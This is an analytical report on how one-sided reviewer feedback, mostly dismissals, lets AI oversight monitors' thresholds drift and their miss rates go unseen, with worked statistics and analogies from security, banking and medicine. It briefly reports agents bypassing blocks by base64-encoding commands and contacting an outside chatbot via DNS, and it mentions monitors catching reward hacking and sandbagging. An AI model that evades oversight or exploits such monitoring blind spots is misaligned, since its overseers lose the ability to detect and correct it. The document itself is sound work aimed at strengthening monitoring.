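# How one-sided reviewer feedback miscalibrates AI oversight monitors over time

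## What does a dismissal tell an AI monitor, and what does it leave out?

An AI monitor is an automated system, often a language model, that reads what another AI system has done and scores how suspicious it looks. Companies use monitors mainly to watch agents, which are AI systems that work through long tasks on their own, running commands, editing files and browsing the web. According to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), effective monitoring can detect an agent's mistakes, attempts at unauthorised actions and pursuit of strategies nobody approved. A detection can then trigger an automatic safeguard or a human review.

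Agents produce far more text than people can read, so a monitor selects a small share of it for human review. If a reviewer finds nothing to act on, they close the item, which is called a dismissal. In the simplest pipelines, a dismissal is the only response a reviewer can record. A developer who later wants to know whether the monitor still works then has a long list of dismissals to go on, which is less informative than it looks.

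### From an agent's action to a closed flag

Suppose a coding agent is blocked from running a command and gets around the restriction by rewriting the command in base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits. (OpenAI has caught its own agents doing this.) After the agent finishes the job, a monitor reads the transcript, the record of what the agent saw, wrote and did, and gives it a score. Any transcript that scores at or above a threshold set by the developer, θ, becomes a flag and joins a queue. A reviewer later opens the flag and either acts on it, for instance by pausing the agent, or dismisses it. A flag that the reviewer judges to be a real problem is an upheld flag.

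*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes the same sequence. An offline monitor reads transcripts after the agent has acted and doesn't intercept anything in real time. Real pipelines can also have more automated filters between the monitor and the reviewer, which can discard a flag before any person sees it.

As far as GovAI knows, only OpenAI and Anthropic have published anything about offline monitoring of their own agents. OpenAI described its system in March 2026. The monitor was then GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the company's most capable models. It read an agent's full context, including the written reasoning, and covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic. Higher-severity cases went to human review within 30 minutes. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a policy paper from the safety organisation Apollo Research,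 Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) calculate from OpenAI's reporting that the company escalated only 10 to 100 in every million trajectories (complete runs of an agent).

The coverage figure depends on which traffic is counted. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports an estimate by the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research that, as of summer 2026, 75% to 94% of agentic traffic from OpenAI's strongest models was eligible for monitoring, compared with 99.2% for OpenAI's internal Codex coding agents. The monitor never scores items outside its coverage, so it can't flag them and reviewers never dismiss them.

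By late October, OpenAI's pipeline included activation probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal activity), a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by a human response, according to *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). When the pipeline works, it can work quickly. In an incident that Pistillo and colleagues recount, an agent had used DNS, the internet's address-lookup system, to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the run ended two and a half hours after that. OpenAI published a report on that flag, but an ordinary dismissal leaves much less of a record.

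### Four outcomes and the rates built from them

Every item an agent produces is either harmful or harmless, and the monitor either flags it or does not. That gives four cells.

| | Flagged (score at or above θ) | Not flagged (score below θ) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Caught (*a*) | Miss (*b*) |
| Harmless | False positive (*c*) | Correctly left alone (*d*) |

The letters stand for the number of items in each cell. The usual measures of a monitor are ratios between them:

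- Recall is the share of harmful items that the monitor flags, *a*/(*a*+*b*). The miss rate is the rest, *b*/(*a*+*b*).
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the monitor flags, *c*/(*c*+*d*).
- Precision is the share of flags that are harmful, *a*/(*a*+*c*).
- The base rate is the share of all items that are harmful, (*a*+*b*)/(*a*+*b*+*c*+*d*).

People often confuse precision with the false-positive rate, but when harm is rare, a monitor can have a low false-positive rate and still have low precision. Hall and Thompson's *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (2026) tested language models as monitors on agent logs in which human reviewers had labelled misbehaviour. With the false-positive rate held at 5%, the strongest models caught nearly all the reward hacking (cheating on how a task is scored) and about 80% of the sandbagging (hiding one's real abilities). If a monitor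 with the sandbagging figures checked a million transcripts of which 100 were harmful, a base rate invented for this example, it would catch 80 of the 100. It would also flag about 50,000 harmless transcripts, so only about one flag in 600 would be correct.

Lowering θ raises both recall and the false-positive rate. Hall and Thompson found that the harder they tried to catch every real problem, the more false alarms they had to sift through. Large deployments have to keep θ high. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that agents on Anthropic's most-used internal platform produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, so a 5% false-positive rate there would mean 2.5 to 5 million false alarms a week. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two per thousand. Since false positives cannot outnumber flags, the false-positive rate can hardly be above 0.2%, but the miss rate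 cannot be determined from these figures.

Which rates a developer can work out depends on what comes back from the reviewers.

| Feedback | Flagged items | Unflagged items | What the developer can compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss-only: someone closed the flag | Harmful and harmless mixed together | Only how many there were | Counts of flags and closures |
| A correct verdict on every flag | Both cells | Only how many there were | Precision, and the false-positive rate very nearly |
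| Random audit: review of items drawn by chance, unflagged ones included | Both cells, by estimate | Both cells, by estimate | All the rates, if the sample is large enough |

The top two rows both describe one-sided feedback, which the monitor receives only on its decisions to flag. Dismiss-only feedback is the weakest form.

The false-positive rate in the middle row can be estimated from verdicts on flags, even though its denominator includes unflagged items, because nearly all transcripts are harmless. Suppose again that a monitor flags 1,500 of a million transcripts, and careful reviewers find that 30 of the flagged transcripts are harmful and 1,470 are harmless. If the monitor missed nothing, the false-positive rate is 1,470 out of 999,970, or 0.147%. If it missed 270 harmful transcripts, the rate is 1,470 out of 999,700, which is still 0.147%. The miss rate, though, is zero in the first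 case and 90% in the second, and reviewers who see only the flags can't tell which case they are in, even if every verdict is correct.

### What a dismissal can mean

Dismiss-only feedback falls short even of that, because people close flags for many reasons. At least six are plausible in a pipeline like OpenAI's:

- The flag was wrong. The agent did something harmless that looked suspicious.
- The flag was right but the matter was minor. An agent sidestepped a rule, nothing came of it, and the reviewer saw no point in a response.
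- It was a duplicate. Pistillo and colleagues note that a monitor which blocks actions generally blocks them one at a time, and that agents keep trying workarounds. One determined agent can therefore fill a queue with flags about a single problem, and a reviewer who has dealt with one of them closes the others.
- It was a known test. Developers and outside testers plant misbehaviour in transcripts to see whether the monitor catches it. The monitor did exactly what it should have done, and there is still nothing to act on.
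- The reviewer had no time. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that sets off 5,000 flags at a company whose staff can review about 50 transcripts a week. That is a backlog of 100 weeks, and closing flags in bulk is an obvious way out of it.
- The reviewer made a mistake. The problem was real and the reviewer did not see it, perhaps after a long run of flags that came to nothing.

Developers know little about how often the last of these happens. Pistillo and colleagues point out that Anthropic did not run extensive evaluations of its human review step, and that OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work. Anthropic's reviewer also comes after automated filtering and AI-written summaries, so an error can enter before the human review begins.

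When reviewers report a false positive, they claim that the monitor should not have flagged the item. When they label an item harmless, they make a claim about the item itself, which a developer could train on. A dismissal without a reason only marks a queue entry as needing no more attention. If the entry was a duplicate or a planted test, treating its dismissal as a false-positive report counts a correct flag as a mistake. If somebody closed the flag without reading it, the dismissal reflects no judgement about the item or the monitor.

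The error can be large. In the example of 1,500 flags, suppose reviewers still uphold 30 and dismiss 1,470, but now for mixed reasons: 1,100 were harmless, 200 were repeats of a real problem, 100 were real but minor, and 70 were closed unread. (These numbers are made up; no developer has published such a breakdown.) Precision is 2% if every dismissal counts as a false positive. If the repeats and minor cases count as harmful, it is at least 22%, and up to 27% depending on how many of the 70 unread flags were harmful. Both calculations use the same log of closures. The developer also has to decide, before counting, whether minor violations count as harmful.

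Recording a reason for each dismissal would clear up much of this ambiguity. Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026), in *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, describe a similar gap in business software where people approve or correct the work of AI agents. A reviewer's deliberate decision to abstain may look identical to a timeout, and a log may show a rejection without the reason for it. They propose that software store each override with a rationale and tags, and record "I should not decide this" separately from silence. Monitoring pipelines may or may not share the problem. Pistillo and colleagues infer from public information that a reviewer must either quickly determine that a flag is a false positive or pause the agent's activity within 30 minutes. If those are the only two options, reviewers dismiss duplicates, planted tests and minor violations as false positives too.

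### Flags that nobody dismissed

A flagged transcript that human reviewers haven't dismissed is not necessarily a confirmed problem, because they may never have seen it. According to Anthropic's figures, its monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts each week, and people review about 50 of them, or one in 2,000.

Anthropic says that its reviews almost always happen within a week of the transcript, so on any given day some flags are open only because they are recent. Automated filters discard most of the rest, and each discard is another model's judgment of the item. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which sets out what outside evaluators could examine at AI companies, recommends counting how many flagged trajectories the filters discard before a reviewer sees them, and reading the incident logs to learn how the company handled past flags.

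The filtering also limits what can be learned from the 50 reviewed cases, because they are the flags that several automated stages in a row rated worst. If reviewers upheld 40 of them, precision would be 80% for those 50, but that would be very weak evidence about the precision of the 100,000.

### When the monitor blocks

Some monitors can stop the agent as well as report on it, and the feedback may then come from someone else. OpenAI runs such a system for customers who use its Astra models. Its developer documentation, *Misalignment monitoring*, explains that the system checks whether an agent is interpreting its user's instructions properly in consequential matters, such as deleting things or moving sensitive data, and can stop the conversation. The system runs slightly behind the agent, so a harmful action may already be complete before the system intervenes. The documentation also warns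 that a flag means only that the actions need review, and that the monitoring can miss issues or flag legitimate activity.

The customer does that review. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* tells users to open the findings, compare them with what they wanted the agent to do, and let the conversation continue if they believe the actions were safe. Choosing to continue is the nearest thing to a dismissal here. The customer knows what the instructions meant, which an internal reviewer has to guess, but also wants the job finished. OpenAI advises anyone who cannot decide to leave the task stopped, so a stopped task may reflect a real problem, an undecided user, or a user who gave up and started again.

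Often, a wrongly blocked user has no button to report that the conversation was fine. On mobile, or for customers whose contracts forbid OpenAI to retain data, the system may end the chat without a detailed explanation, and the user cannot resume it. The same applies to conversations that the system stops in the API, the interface through which other companies' software calls the model. With both kinds of monitor, neither the reviewer nor the customer receives anything to respond to when the monitor lets an action through.

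### Two meanings of calibration

"Calibrated" has two senses here. It can mean that a monitor's scores match probabilities, so that 80% of the items scoring 0.8 are harmful. It can also mean that the threshold still produces the error rates the developer chose it for. For example, if the developer set θ to give a miss rate of 20% and a false-positive rate of 0.15%, it still gives those rates on this week's traffic. The second sense is the one that matters for a monitor whose feedback consists of dismissals, and "calibrated threshold" has that meaning from here on.

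Neither sense implies the other. Suppose a monitor's scores match the true probabilities of harm. If we square every score and the threshold θ, the monitor flags the same items with the same error rates, but its scores no longer match the probabilities. Conversely, suppose that blatant sabotage scores 0.9 and subtle sabotage 0.3, that 90% of items at the higher score and 30% at the lower are harmful, and that θ is 0.5. These scores match the probabilities. If harmful items divide evenly between the two kinds, the monitor misses half of them. If the agents change until 80% of harmful items are subtle, it misses 80% of them, even though its scores still match the probabilities and θ hasn't changed.

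Hall and Thompson could hold the false-positive rate at 5% and measure recall because people had labelled the logs whether or not a model would flag them. A live pipeline with one-sided feedback has no such labels for transcripts that score below θ. Suppose a developer picks a threshold that misses 20% of harmful transcripts, and some months later it misses 60%. With a million transcripts a week, 100 of them harmful, and 1,500 false positives, weekly flags would fall from 1,580 to 1,540. That drop of 40 is about as much as the count would vary from week to week by chance.

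## Which way does the threshold move when reviewers can only dismiss?

Dismissals change the threshold θ only when a person or a program acts on them, so which way it moves depends on what the developer does. A developer might leave θ alone, raise it because reviewers keep dismissing flags, lower it after a missed problem becomes public, or reset it every week so that reviewers get as many flags as they can read.

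No published study appears to follow the threshold of a dismiss-only AI monitor over time, so the evidence comes from computer security, banking and mathematical models. The worked numbers in this section describe one invented monitor that scores 10,000 items a week, 100 of them harmful. Scores for harmless items follow N(0,1), a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Scores for harmful items follow N(2,1), the same curve shifted up two units, so the two groups overlap.

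| θ | Flags a week | False positives | Recall | Precision | Share dismissed by perfect reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 731 | 661 | 69% | 9% | 91% |
| 2.0 | 275 | 225 | 50% | 18% | 82% |
| 2.5 | 92 | 61 | 31% | 33% | 67% |
| 3.0 | 29 | 13 | 16% | 54% | 46% |

A reviewer would much rather work at θ = 3.0 than at 1.5, because there are 96% fewer flags and most are right. But the monitor then misses 84 harmful items a week instead of 31. Real alerts can show the same trade-off. *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) used past data to test a system that predicts drops in performance. Raising its alert threshold from 3 to 5 increased precision from 68% to 74% and cut recall from 21% to 8.5%.

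### Ignoring the dismissals

If nobody acts on the dismissals, θ stays at, say, 2.0 while the traffic changes. Suppose the agents take on stranger but still harmless work, and the average harmless score rises by half a unit. Weekly flags jump from 275 to 711, which reviewers will notice, and the miss rate stays at 50%. If the harmful behaviour becomes subtler instead, and its average score falls from 2 to 1, weekly flags fall from 275 to 241. That would look like an improvement to anyone watching the queue, but the miss rate rises from 50% to 84%.

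*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) measured how well frozen thresholds hold up in cyberattack detection. The researchers fixed the thresholds in advance with a budget of ten false positives a day. The detectors kept most of their recall and exceeded the budget only slightly on average, but they went well over it on some days. These results are fairly reassuring about ordinary variation, but less informative about agents whose behaviour changes with each new model.

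When the monitor is a language model, freezing θ may not keep its behavior fixed, because how readily the model flags something as suspicious can depend on what else is in its context. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) studied models that check worked solutions for errors, and found that they flagged less when their context already contained an earlier round of checking and repair. The models got no detectably better at telling correct solutions from faulty ones. Their detection of real errors fell by between 0.3 and 1.6 percentage points, while false alarms fell several times further. The change was worth having on balance, but a developer who saw only the false alarms could not have known that.

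### Counting dismissals as wrong flags

Suppose the developer treats each dismissal as a wrong flag and decides that about half of all flags should hold up. A simple rule would update the threshold every week:

θ ← θ + η(0.5 − share of flags upheld)

Here η sets the step size. θ rises when reviewers uphold fewer than half of the flags and falls when they uphold more than half.

If θ starts at 1.5 with η = 0.1 and reviewers judge every flag correctly, they uphold 9% of flags in the first week, so θ rises by 0.1 × (0.5 − 0.09), or about 0.04. It passes 2.0 after about 14 weeks and 2.5 after about 35, and reaches 2.7 after a year. It stops near 2.9, where a week's flags contain about 18 harmful items and 18 harmless ones. Recall has then fallen from 69% to 18%, while the visible dismissal rate has steadily improved from 91% to 50%. The monitor now misses 82 harmful items each week, but the rule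 doesn't count missed items, so they can't lower θ.

The case above assumed perfect reviewers. If reviewers uphold only half of the truly harmful flags, the share upheld is half the precision. Precision is always below 100%, so the share upheld is always below 0.5 and θ rises without limit. The steps get smaller as precision improves, but after one year θ is about 3.2 and recall is near 12%, and after two years recall is about 3%. If reviewers uphold 80% of the harmful flags, θ stops rising, but only once precision reaches 62.5%, where recall is again about 12%.

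Dismiss-only feedback produces no upheld labels, so the recorded share upheld is zero every week, whatever the reviewers thought, and θ rises by 0.05 a week. It reaches 3.0 in week 30 and 4.1 after a year, when the monitor flags about two items a week. Nine in ten of those items are harmful, but the rule still raises θ. A gentler rule might raise θ a little for each dismissal instead of each week. θ would then rise more slowly as flags became scarce, but it would never fall.

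### What analysts did with noisy security rules

Dismissals can also narrow a monitor when people edit it by hand, with no automatic update. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, traced nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules that detect cyberattacks in computer logs. When a rule raises too many false alarms, a maintainer can add an exclusion, which makes the rule ignore certain circumstances. For example, one rule looks for programs reading the part of Windows memory that holds passwords. In 2021 a maintainer added a line exempting the Windows program taskhostw.exe because it kept setting off the rule.

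Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force three years after being added. Exclusions lasted just as long on rules that were the only defence against a particular technique, so people do not seem to have reviewed the risky ones first. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran offer the mundane explanation that someone has the job of adding an exclusion when the noise starts, but nobody has the job of removing it later.

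Each exclusion in SigmaHQ's rules was a sensible response to a false alarm, but together the exclusions made the rules narrower. Of those that name a file path, 64% apply to any program with a suitable filename, which an attacker can choose without special access. The case is only a partial match for dismiss-only review, because an exclusion isn't a threshold and SigmaHQ's maintainers respond to reports from many organisations instead of working through one queue. They also withdrew some exclusions, which reviewers who can only dismiss could not do.

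### When the damage is small

The same update rule can be harmless or even useful. Suppose the monitor separates the groups better, with harmful scores following N(4,1), and everything else stays the same. With perfect reviewers, θ stops near 2.3, recall falls from 99% to 95%, and false positives fall from 661 a week to about 95. Most developers would welcome that trade. If reviewers upheld only half of the harmful flags, θ would still have no upper limit, but recall after a year would be 88% instead of 12%.

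A higher base rate can reverse the direction. If 2,000 of the 10,000 items were harmful and the scores overlapped as they did originally, 72% of flags at θ = 1.5 would be correct. The rule would then lower the threshold to about 0.8, and recall would rise from 69% to 89%.

The threshold also depends on the target. With the original monitor and perfect reviewers, a target of 10% upheld instead of 50% would leave θ near 1.5 and recall at 68%. But a sensible target depends on the base rate and on how well the scores separate, and the developer cannot learn either from dismissals.

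Real alert streams can contain a much smaller share of true attacks than the invented one. In one large security operation, about 0.01% of daily alerts related to true attacks, according to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026). A rule that aimed for half of the alerts it let through to be true attacks would silence nearly all alerts. Many of the dismissals would not mean that the alert was wrong. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran cite a finding that 49% of alerts in one security centre correctly matched activity that turned out to have a business justification.

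Monitors that add up evidence over time also have some protection. *KAISEN* (2026), a system for checking whether medical risk models treat groups of patients fairly, adds up small deviations until the total crosses a threshold. Doubling that threshold reduced false alarms more than fivefold, while the number of artificial shifts detected fell only from 41 to 38 out of 48. A lasting problem keeps adding to the total, so the total usually crosses even a high threshold eventually. But detection took longer, averaging about 3,400 patients instead of 1,800. An AI monitor that summed suspicion over an agent's whole run might also lose little recall, but it could detect a harmful action, such as deleting a database, too late to prevent the damage.

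### Punishing only the misses

Missed problems sometimes come to light through a leak, an accident or a lawsuit. If these are the only errors that have consequences, the sensible response is to flag more. Takáts (2011), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, worked this out for banks, which must tell the government about transactions that look like money laundering. A bank pays a fine if it fails to report a transaction that the government later prosecutes, but not if it reports an innocent customer.

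In the model, the bank first pays to monitor a transaction and receives a high or low signal that is right with probability δ. It then decides whether to file a report, at cost *c*. The government can't see the signal, only whether the bank filed a report. It investigates reported transactions harder than unreported ones, and fines the bank *F* if it finds laundering that the bank did not report.

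Consider a transaction with a low signal. It is probably innocent, but there is some probability β₀ that it is laundering, and a probability *I*₀ that the government will investigate it successfully without a report. Staying silent therefore costs the bank β₀ × *I*₀ × *F* on average. Once that exceeds *c*, the bank saves money by reporting the transaction anyway. It will report everything if

*F* > *c* / (β₀ × *I*₀)

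In an invented example, 10% of transactions are laundering and the signal is right 90% of the time. A transaction with a high signal is then laundering half the time, and one with a low signal 1.2% of the time. Suppose the government's best policy is to investigate successfully 82% of reported transactions and 2% of the others. If a report costs $100, any fine above $410,000 makes the bank report everything. A very small fine also fails, because if monitoring a transaction costs $10, the bank won't monitor unless the fine is at least about $15,600.

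In the model, when the fine is between those two figures, the government prosecutes 74% of the laundering. When the fine is above $410,000, it prosecutes 16%, the same share as if the bank had reported nothing. The average investigative effort per transaction is the same, but above $410,000 the government no longer knows where to direct it. Higher fines therefore first increase prosecutions and then reduce them.

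American figures are consistent with this account. Takáts shows in the 2006 working-paper version that banks' reports grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004, as fines rose. Prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. The US agency that receives the reports complained that banks were filing them "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious". This is an imperfect test because prosecutions can fall for other reasons and nobody can measure laundering directly.

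Evidence from Europe is mixed. *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data* (Unger and van Waarden, 2009) found that reporting rose and the quality of the information fell in most countries, but that the Netherlands avoided this problem. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks' reports before and after inspections and found that inspected banks filed more reports, and that the increase was not limited to low-quality ones. So pressure to report more doesn't always produce low-quality reports. An inspector can look at how a bank makes its decisions, whereas the fine in Takáts's model depends only on whether a missed case is later discovered.

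The same arithmetic applies to AI agents. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) tested a monitor on 125 deliberately difficult agent actions. The penalty was 50 points for letting the most dangerous kind of action through and 1 point for sending a safe one to a reviewer. The policy with the lowest total penalty sent almost everything to the reviewer. Turan points out that this result depends on the 50-to-1 ratio, which he chose. A company that has just been through a public scandal may well choose a higher ratio.

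Precision can be very low when a company chooses to flag generously, as in Amazon's scans of AI training data. US law requires online services to report suspected child sexual abuse material to a national clearing house. In 2025, Amazon filed 1,098,047 such reports about images and videos it had scanned before training its models. Human reviewers later confirmed 4,376 and found that the other 99.60% were false positives. Amazon said it deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold", according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*.

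Wrongly discarding an image does almost no harm to a training set, so fear of punishment need not be the reason. But the false reports reached the clearing house before Amazon retracted them. Better precision alone wouldn't have made the reports useful. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026), police could act on none of them because they contained no information about location or suspect.

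Takáts proposes lower fines and a fee for each report, so that whoever raises an alarm pays something for the attention it uses. A developer could charge a similar fee internally by billing reviewers' hours to the team that sets the threshold θ. If the fee is too high, the team has a reason to raise θ again.

### Filling a fixed review budget

A developer may skip judging dismissals and set θ so that the monitor produces as many flags as the reviewers can handle. Suppose the invented monitor's budget is 275 flags a week, which initially means θ = 2.0 and a miss rate of 50%. Each row below changes one thing about the traffic.

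| What changes | Flags if θ stayed at 2.0 | θ that gives 275 flags | Miss rate at that θ | Precision at that θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 275 | 2.0 | 50% | 18% |
| Traffic doubles, with the same base rate | 550 | 2.3 | 63% | 27% |
| Harmful items rise from 100 to 400 | 418 | 2.3 | 60% | 58% |
| Harmless scores rise by 0.5 | 711 | 2.5 | 68% | 12% |
| Harmful scores fall by 1 | 241 | 1.9 | 83% | 6% |

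The reviewers have the same amount of work in every row. When harmful items quadruple, the monitor misses 240 a week instead of 50, and θ rises just as the agents become more dangerous. If reviewers recorded which flags they upheld, the jump in precision from 18% to 58% would be an obvious warning, but a dismiss-only log shows the same 275 closures as the week before. In the last row, even full verdicts would mislead the developer, because lower precision could easily be mistaken for better behaviour.

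The budget's effect also depends on what it counts. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, the recommended system opened about 113 case files a day, of which only 6.6 involved no attack. It raised alerts on every account an attacker had touched, which produced 4.3 files per detected attack. A limit on false positives would hardly have reduced the workload, while a limit on total files would have cut files about real attacks.

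A fixed budget does make sense in one respect, because flags that nobody has time to read properly do little good. Turan simulated a reviewer who is reliable up to a certain number of reviews and then gets worse. With a capacity of 50 reviews, the safest policy sent the reviewer 72% of actions and let 22% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 39% when every action was sent. With a capacity of 25, the best share fell to 64%. These figures depend on an assumed decline in the reviewer's reliability, which Turan did not measure in people. They support some limit on flags, but the best limit also depends on how much the monitor misses, which a developer cannot work out from the reviewers' capacity alone.

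### Slow rises and sudden falls

Unlike Takáts's bank, which leaves the government to read its flags, a developer whose own staff read them spends time on false positives every week. Misses hurt the developer only occasionally, when one becomes an incident. The threshold will therefore probably creep up for months and then drop suddenly.

The invented monitor illustrates this too. Suppose it uses the weekly rule with perfect reviewers, one in every 2,000 missed items becomes a public incident, and the developer puts θ back to 1.5 after an incident. An incident has an even chance of happening within the first 28 weeks. By week 28, θ has risen to about 2.4, recall is down to 35%, and the reviewers are used to around 120 flags a week. After the reset they get 731, and 91% deserve dismissal. The share of flags upheld is back at its lowest, so θ immediately starts to rise again at its fastest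 rate.

Nobody has shown this whole cycle in a real AI monitor, but there is evidence for parts of it. Long and Evans's analysis of detection rules, summarised by Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, found that maintainers alternated between widening coverage and suppressing false positives in roughly a third of rules, without settling. When maintainers reversed a change, they typically did so within five days. This suggests that people quickly correct the mistakes they notice and leave the others in place, although the timing doesn't show whether incidents prompted the corrections. In banking, reports grew rapidly after the September 11 attacks in 2001 and the tougher law that followed.

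The most prominent recent case in AI concerned what reviewers decided after a flag. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account for violent content. Reviewers banned the user but did not alert the police, because they saw no credible and imminent plan. Eight months later the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, as DW reported. In a letter to the Canadian government, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote that the company would refer the same account to the police under its current criteria. She also promised that the company would periodically review the thresholds its automated systems use to detect possible violence.

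The timing only partly fits a threshold that falls suddenly after an incident. By O'Leary's account, OpenAI had loosened its referral criteria several months before the letter, and so before the shooting. Afterwards it made further promises, but promising to review a threshold doesn't lower it. In September 2026 British Columbia sued the company for failing to warn the police. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reported, in its account of the lawsuit, that OpenAI had never delivered the promised reforms.

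## Would more feedback of the same kind correct the error?

If a developer distrusts a log of dismissals, hiring more reviewers, waiting for more data, or asking for a careful verdict on every flag will not reveal the miss rate. The miss rate stays unknown even when every flag gets a correct verdict, as in the earlier example of 1,500 flags. More verdicts only make the estimate of precision more exact. Statisticians and computer scientists have studied this problem for decades, but their evidence comes from mathematical models and from comparable fields such as medicine, lending and spam filtering, not from AI monitors.

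### Two companies with the same log

Imagine two companies whose monitors each score 1,000 items a day and flag 20 of them. Reviewers judge every flag correctly.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Flags a day | 20 | 20 |
| Upheld flags | 10 | 10 |
| Precision | 50% | 50% |
| Harmful items not flagged | 2 | 90 |
| Recall | 83% | 10% |

The companies differ only in the last two rows, which neither of them can see. The standard error on precision falls from about 11 percentage points after one day to about a third of a point after 1,000 days. The extra data doesn't make recall any clearer, because the log, however long, is equally probable at both companies. By Bayes' rule, someone who initially thought the two cases equally likely should still think so after 1,000 days.

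Statisticians call a quantity like this non-identifiable, meaning that different values would produce the same data. A developer can address this by examining some unflagged items or by assuming something about them. For example, if half the items scoring just above θ are harmful, some of those just below it probably are too. That assumption is reasonable close to θ, but it helps little with harmful behaviour that scores very low.

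### Checking mostly the positives

Doctors have the same difficulty when the definitive test for a disease is expensive or invasive, because they mostly give it to patients who tested positive on a cheaper screening test. Suppose 10,000 people take a screening test and 500 of them are ill. The test is positive for 300 of the 500, so its recall is 60%, and for 475 healthy people. Doctors give the definitive test to everyone who screened positive and to a random 4% of the others.

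| Screening result | Found ill | Found healthy | No definitive test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 300 | 475 | 0 |
| Negative | 8 | 361 | 8,856 |

Calculating recall from only the patients with a definitive result gives 300 out of 308, or 97%, which is too high because most of the missed patients are in the last column. This error is called verification bias, and *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces its analysis to Begg and Greenes in 1983. Their correction uses the negatives that doctors checked. Of those 369 people, 8 were ill. At the same rate, about 200 of all 9,225 negatives would be ill, which brings recall back to 60%.

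The correction works here because doctors chose the 4% at random. If they had chosen people with worrying symptoms, the 8 in 369 would overstate illness among the rest. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* warns that choosing patients on information beyond the test result can bias even the predictive values, which include precision. If doctors had checked no negatives, the calculation would give 300 out of 300, a recall of 100%, with no data to correct it.

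The NBA reviews every foul call in the last two minutes of close games, but only those non-calls that its reviewers consider important. Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Missed Fouls under Selective Review*, counted 591 correct calls, 47 incorrect calls and 170 missed fouls in the reports on 223 games. Precision was 93%. Recall was at most 591 out of 761, or 78%, because any missed foul that the reviewers left out would lower it. If they listed only 60% of the missed fouls, recall was 68%, and if they listed 30%, it was 51%. The strict lower bound is 2.4%, which assumes that every uncalled contact was a foul. Reviewing more games the same way would make the 78% more exact but would not produce a useful lower bound. Recall is even harder to estimate for an AI monitor with one-sided feedback, because its developer doesn't have even a partial list of misses.

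Reviewing only flagged items can still show which of two monitors has higher recall. Guan and Zhou cite a result by Pepe and Alonzo that checking only the positives is enough to compare the recall of two tests. Suppose two monitors read the same transcripts, and reviewers correctly judge everything that either one flags. If one catches 45 harmful items and the other 30, the first has 1.5 times the recall of the second, because the total number of harmful items is the same for both. But that total is unknown, so the two recalls could be 90% and 60%, or 3% and 2%.

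In machine learning, this problem is usually called selective labels, a term associated with a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues. For example, if a judge detains a defendant, the court can't find out whether they would have reoffended on release. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) finds that when the judge knows things that the records leave out, the data may only narrow the answer to a range. The data can give a single answer if the labelled cases are typical of unlabelled cases with the same recorded features, and if every sort of case has some chance of getting a label. A fixed threshold breaks the second condition because an item that scores below θ never reaches a reviewer.

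### Tasting apples that look fine

*Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 1992) introduced the problem of an inspector who has to guess from an apple's appearance whether it is rotten. Tasting the apple would settle the question but make it unsellable. If the inspector lets the apple through, they don't find out whether it was rotten. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (Grant and Leslie, 2021) applies the problem to credit card fraud, which is very close to flagging because a company finds out straight away whether a payment was fraudulent only if it investigates.

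The remedy is to taste some apples that look fine. Brantley, Sharaf and Daumé (2020), in *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance*, describe one of Helmbold and colleagues' rules, under which a program tastes an apple that it would otherwise have let through with probability

√((*m* + 1) / *t*)

Here *m* is the number of mistakes found and *t* is the number of apples tasted. After 100 apples with no mistakes, the probability is 10%. After 10,000 apples it is 1% if there were no mistakes, but still 10% if there were 99. Brantley and colleagues used the rule in a program that decides when to ask an expert and when to rely on a cheap automatic labeller. If the program wrongly relies on the labeller, it gets no feedback showing the mistake. They tested the program on three language tasks with a simulated expert and found that apple tasting was important in reducing the number of expert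 labels it needed.

This remedy can require many wasted checks. Suppose a million items come in 1,000 types, with 1,000 items of each, and at most one type is harmful. A program that learned whether each item was harmful would miss one harmful item and flag that type from then on. With one-sided feedback, a program that never flags anything could miss all 1,000 harmful items and receive no feedback that reveals the error. A program that flags one item of each type finds the harmful type but produces about 1,000 false positives. Each of the programs with one-sided feedback makes about 1,000 mistakes, which is the square root of the number of items.

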